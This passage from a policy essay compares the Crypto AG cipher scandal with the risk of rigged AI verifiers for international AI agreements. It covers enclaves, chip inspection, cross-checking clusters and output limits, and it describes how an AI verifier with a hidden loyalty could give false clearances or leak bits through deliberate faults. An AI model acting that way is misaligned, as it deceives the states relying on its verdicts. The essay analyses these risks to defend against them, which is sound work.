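4. The real files went, encrypted, into a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that its operator cannot see into. The enclave ran the signed program, released the result to the researcher and shut down.

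The whole process took 28 minutes, nearly all of it spent on reaching agreement. Transferring the files and running the program took 71 seconds.

The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a program this way, but it involved no real secrets. It used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of a secret model, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of a secret test. Trask and colleagues did not try to hide the model's architecture. They also left large clusters, where the timing of messages between chips could leak information, for later work.

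The enclave ran on an Nvidia chip in Microsoft's cloud, and the two companies' own services confirmed that it was genuine. A third party could run that check instead, but then both sides would have to trust the third party. Both sides could read the program, but they took the machine largely on trust, much as Crypto AG's customers did.

The nonprofit OpenMined ran a second trial with Google DeepMind in 2026. In *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined concedes that the first trial had missed the central milestone because it used only public material. The second trial used Google's proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and unreleased test questions from the Singapore AI Safety Institute and MLCommons, an organisation that produces AI benchmarks. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) report in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*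 that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the questions.

Google also supplied the cloud on which the test ran, which a rival state would be unlikely to accept. The technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (2026), adds that an enclave keeps both sides' secrets only with the help of the procedure built on top of it. Inspectors would therefore have to check the procedure as well as the chip.

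Harack writes that the 2024 approach could be applied at scale today. That claim goes beyond what the trial tested, and Harack doubts that such hardware would hold if the United States or China tried hard to break it. Baker and colleagues cite evidence that supports this doubt. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in security features of this kind from Intel and its competitor AMD.

### Building equipment from inspected parts

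A sound published design gives little protection if the delivered machine does not match it. The machine that the Swiss army examined did not match its documentation.

To guard against a supplier that secretly serves one side, a customer can build the equipment itself, as Iraq preferred to do, or watch the supplier build it. But messages encrypted with a perfect copy of an NSA algorithm would have been just as readable as those encrypted with the original, so building the equipment only helps a customer that can also judge the design.

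AI chips are much harder to check than cipher machines. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. According to Harack and colleagues, an inspector could in theory photograph one layer with a scanning microscope, strip it off and photograph the next, but this destroys the chip. Nobody knows how to prove that another chip is identical to the one destroyed. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. The layout stayed the same, and the change would have been very hard to detect even with an electron microscope.

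Joint supervision of the factory would be more reliable, but chip companies would resist it to protect their trade secrets. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call computing equipment that both sides trust "a tall order", though they think physical inspections can often make up for missing technology.

The Oxford report and Baker and colleagues both describe separate, simpler checking devices as a promising alternative to trusting the AI chips. An older factory could make these devices while both sides watch. All parties would use the same open design, scan the finished devices, dismantle a random sample and physically limit what the rest could transmit. Harack and colleagues think this might take only several months of focused work. But an AI verifier needs fast chips of its own, which these simple devices cannot replace.

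Repeating the training is the closest equivalent to rebuilding the model itself. Baker and colleagues discuss a way for inspectors to check another state's training records by rerunning randomly chosen segments and seeing whether they get roughly the same weights. Randomizing the order of the training data prevents a cheater from arranging it to fake the result. The parties could use the same method to confirm that their own verifier had learned only from the files they inspected. But the method would not show that those files were harmless, and researchers have done only limited testing of it.

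### Examining units at random

When customers choose which units to dismantle, a supplier can't prepare a few secure ones for inspection. This would have made little difference to a single Crypto AG customer, whose machines usually all had the same weakness. It would have helped more if all buyers had drawn their machines by lot from a common stock, because the company could not then have reserved the 50 secure HC-740s for banks. Some of those might have gone to governments that the NSA was targeting, and banks might have received weakened machines.

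Random inspection is much better at finding widespread tampering than a single rigged part. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 chips and inspectors destroy 100 of them to look inside. If ten chips are rigged, the inspectors have about a 65 percent chance of picking at least one. If only one is rigged, the chance is 10 percent. Harack and colleagues make the same distinction and warn that random inspection cannot protect a system that a single altered part would expose. The inspectors must also be able to recognise the tampering, which the Swiss army's experts could not do.

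### Verifiers that check each other

Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation, recommends giving up on advanced chips that both sides trust. In this design, each state treats any digital device it did not make at home as untrustworthy, even after an inspection. The system would work like this:

1. Small devices on the network cables of the inspected data centre turn the passing traffic into hashes. A hash is a short string that identifies a piece of data without revealing it.
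2. Only the hashes go to the inspecting state. The inspected state keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspecting state picks some hashes at random, and the inspected state has to enter the matching data into a sealed environment on its own premises.
4. That environment contains at least three small computer clusters. Each side supplies one, and a third party supplies another. Each cluster repeats the original computation and checks whether it complied with the rules.
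5. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they agree, both sides receive the same short answer. If they disagree, no verdict leaves the environment and an investigation begins.

The two sides would jointly inspect only simple parts without computing logic, such as a splitter made of fused glass fibres that sends both sides the same light signal. Cankaya points out that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

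The nearest equivalent for a Crypto AG customer would have been to encipher each message twice, using independent keys and machines from unrelated makers. An eavesdropper would then generally have had to break both ciphers. Comparing the output of two Crypto AG machines would not have revealed the rigging, because a rigged machine worked exactly as designed.

An AI verifier could run inside each cluster, but if all three clusters used the same model, a secret loyalty would produce three identical wrong verdicts. Using different models creates another problem, because they would sometimes disagree even if none had a secret loyalty. If they differed on 2 percent of 1,000 cases, the parties would have 20 disputes to investigate, and a deliberate false clearance could look like an ordinary disagreement.

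Cankaya relies on the fact that a party cheating on a treaty has to hide it, and a single failure to do so can be ruinous. But this risk deters cheating only if the other parties recognise that what they have found is deliberate, and the weaknesses that customers found in Crypto AG's machines were taken for mistakes.

The parties would therefore have to agree in advance how to respond to an unexplained fault. Each step would require more disclosure, until they could tell whether the cause was error or malice. Crypto AG's customers had no such procedure, so an unexplained fault usually led only to a repair. Cankaya has not worked out this procedure and presents the whole design as a working draft for others to criticise.

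### What a second supplier adds

Suppose there is a probability of 0.3 that a hidden owner has captured any one supplier. A state that uses two suppliers and compares their verdicts will miss a false one only if both are rigged. If the captures are independent, the probability of that is:

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

If one agency is behind both suppliers, the probability that both are rigged is still 0.3, and the state has paid for a second verifier without becoming any safer. Most pairs of suppliers would fall in between. If r is the correlation between the two captures, from 0 to 1, the probability is 0.09 + 0.21 × r. With r at 0.5, it is about 0.2.

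The cipher trade was near the bad end of this range. Egypt left Crypto AG for Mils Electronic, which Western intelligence reportedly also controlled, and a Swiss customer who had added Omnisec as a second supplier might have been no better protected.

A state could keep r low by choosing suppliers from countries that distrust each other. A verifier under American control and one under Chinese control would both be rigged, but rarely in favour of the same side. The suppliers would also need separate chips and software, which is difficult while TSMC dominates advanced AI chip manufacturing.

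A third supplier helps most if all three have to agree. If each supplier independently has a 0.3 probability of being rigged, the probability that all three are rigged is 0.027, while the probability that at least two are, enough to win a majority vote, is 0.216. But requiring unanimity lets any one supplier block a verdict.

Extra suppliers also make leaks more likely. If two independent suppliers both see a state's secrets, the probability that at least one is rigged is 0.51. A second verifier protects well against false verdicts, but a state should therefore add one only if neither verifier can send anything out by itself.

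### Evidence from outside the verifier

States would also depend less on an AI verifier if they had other ways to catch a violation. Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" verification layers. They think each could be enough on its own to verify compliance if fully developed, and that together the layers would compensate for one another's weaknesses.

| Layer | How it would reveal a violation | What it depends on |
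|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips record which models and data they used | The chips' designers and manufacturers |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | The makers of the taps |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and similar readings don't fit the declared work | The makers of the sensors and of the computers that analyse the readings |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report what they know | Someone who knows and is willing to talk |
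| Interviews | Inspectors notice contradictions | Accomplices who lie badly |
| National intelligence | Agencies find their own evidence | Agencies that act on it or share it |

Crypto AG's history is a fair test of the last three safeguards. The Swiss police could not confirm what a whistleblower told them in 1977, Iran's interrogators could learn nothing about the owners from Hans Bühler, and Swiss intelligence kept the secret for its own use. Each safeguard failed for a different reason, which supports the claim that they are largely independent but also shows that several can fail at once.

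The first three layers need more research before states can rely on them. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around them until there has been substantial progress, and many of the devices do not exist yet.

### Limits on what can leave

A limit on output would not have protected Crypto AG's customers, because a cipher machine has to send long messages. Such a limit is feasible for an AI verifier, which can do its work with very short answers, but the parties would still have to trust whoever released those answers.

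Cankaya proposes that the inspected state's equipment convert each answer from light into an electrical signal, then send it out again as new light at a time the verifier did not choose. This removes information hidden in the timing or the light itself. A splitter returns a copy to the device that sent the answer, so the device can confirm that nobody altered it.

A rigged cluster still has one way to leak information. It can be made to give a wrong verdict, so that the clusters disagree and no answer comes out, and the interruption serves as a signal. Suppose the parties run 100 checks and tolerate up to five such faults. By spoiling different checks, a rigged device can produce about 79 million patterns, which can carry 26 bits, enough to give the locations of two missiles among 1,000 silos. If the parties tolerate only one fault, there are 101 patterns, which carry fewer than seven bits,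 too few to identify even one silo. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on such a limit in advance.

Human inspectors could take over when the automatic checks are inconclusive. But a person's memory cannot be wiped, so Harack and colleagues consider extreme arrangements in which inspectors report one bit per judgement and then live in isolation for years. They suggest that inspectors could send that bit with, for example, a flag visible from far outside the building.

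### Updates and replacement

Crypto AG's repairs were updates that the company chose for its customers, as when it gave Egypt the NSA's repair for the T-450.

Parties to an agreement could require both sides to examine and sign every change to an AI verifier, and have the computers reject any unsigned change. They could also compare the model's hash with that of the approved version before each use, so that a host could not secretly replace it. But signatures stop only secret changes, and the Egyptians would probably have approved the NSA's repair because it did fix the fault they had complained about. A veto over updates can also do harm, because a state that benefits from a known flaw can refuse to approve the repair.

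Old records give some protection against flaws that nobody has noticed yet. In Cankaya's design, the inspecting state can demand data from past computations and check it with newer software. A hidden owner would then have to fool future verifiers as well as the current one.

Parties that lose confidence in a supplier need to be able to switch to another. Crypto AG's customers were free to switch, but a common standard for machines from several makers would have made it much easier. Parties using an AI verifier could keep their records in a format that other systems can read and have a replacement ready. They could also agree that human inspectors will take over during the switch.

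If the supplier is easy to replace, a party that is cheating might demand a new one just before the old one discovers a violation. The supplier should still be easy to replace, but a party that abandons the agreement should lose something valuable. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could place some of their AI computers in a neutral country and risk losing them if they left the agreement.

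### States that cannot inspect for themselves

Many states lack the experts that most of these safeguards require, as Belgium did in the Maximator years. Harack expects countries that import AI to benefit from services with strong guarantees, such as proof that a service cannot keep their data. But a guarantee protects a state only if someone it trusts has checked it.

Such states could pay for a joint team of inspectors from several countries. Public bounties would also help, because these states would hear about each flaw at the same time as the great powers. They should not count on experts from the supplier's host country, since the Swiss defence ministry refused to lend its cryptologists to check machines for foreign buyers.

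Small states might also be safer if every party had to use the same device and drew its units by lot, because a great power could not then give a small state a weaker unit without risking getting a weak one itself. This would not protect the small state from a backdoor that only its maker could use, or from two great powers that had agreed to read everyone else's secrets. Small states would still need to take part in the inspections and have a verifier that neither power had supplied.

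### What a neutral party can still do

Harack and colleagues propose a data centre in a country that is not closely aligned with either side. Both sides would help build it, inspect its equipment and guard it, and nothing would enter or leave without the consent of both. Each side might reserve the right to erase or destroy everything in it that stores data.

A neutral host still has some power over such a place. It can cut off the electricity, keep inspectors out or seize the building. The Oxford report suggests this gives the host little political influence, especially if there are several sites in different countries, so that no single host can threaten to shut the system down. The larger obstacle is security, because no publicly known solution would reliably keep out a determined great power.

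Cankaya would instead put the sealed environment inside the inspected state's own data centre, so that the state's secrets never leave it, even in encrypted form. A neutral country would not need to host the environment, but it could supply the third cluster.

A neutral party is most useful in jobs where the others would notice if it took sides. Both sides would know at once if a host locked out their inspectors, and they could watch a convener draw the lots that decide which chips to dismantle. A neutral country could also hold the bounty money or chair the investigation of a fault. But a supplier of the only verifier could take sides unnoticed for decades, as Crypto AG did.
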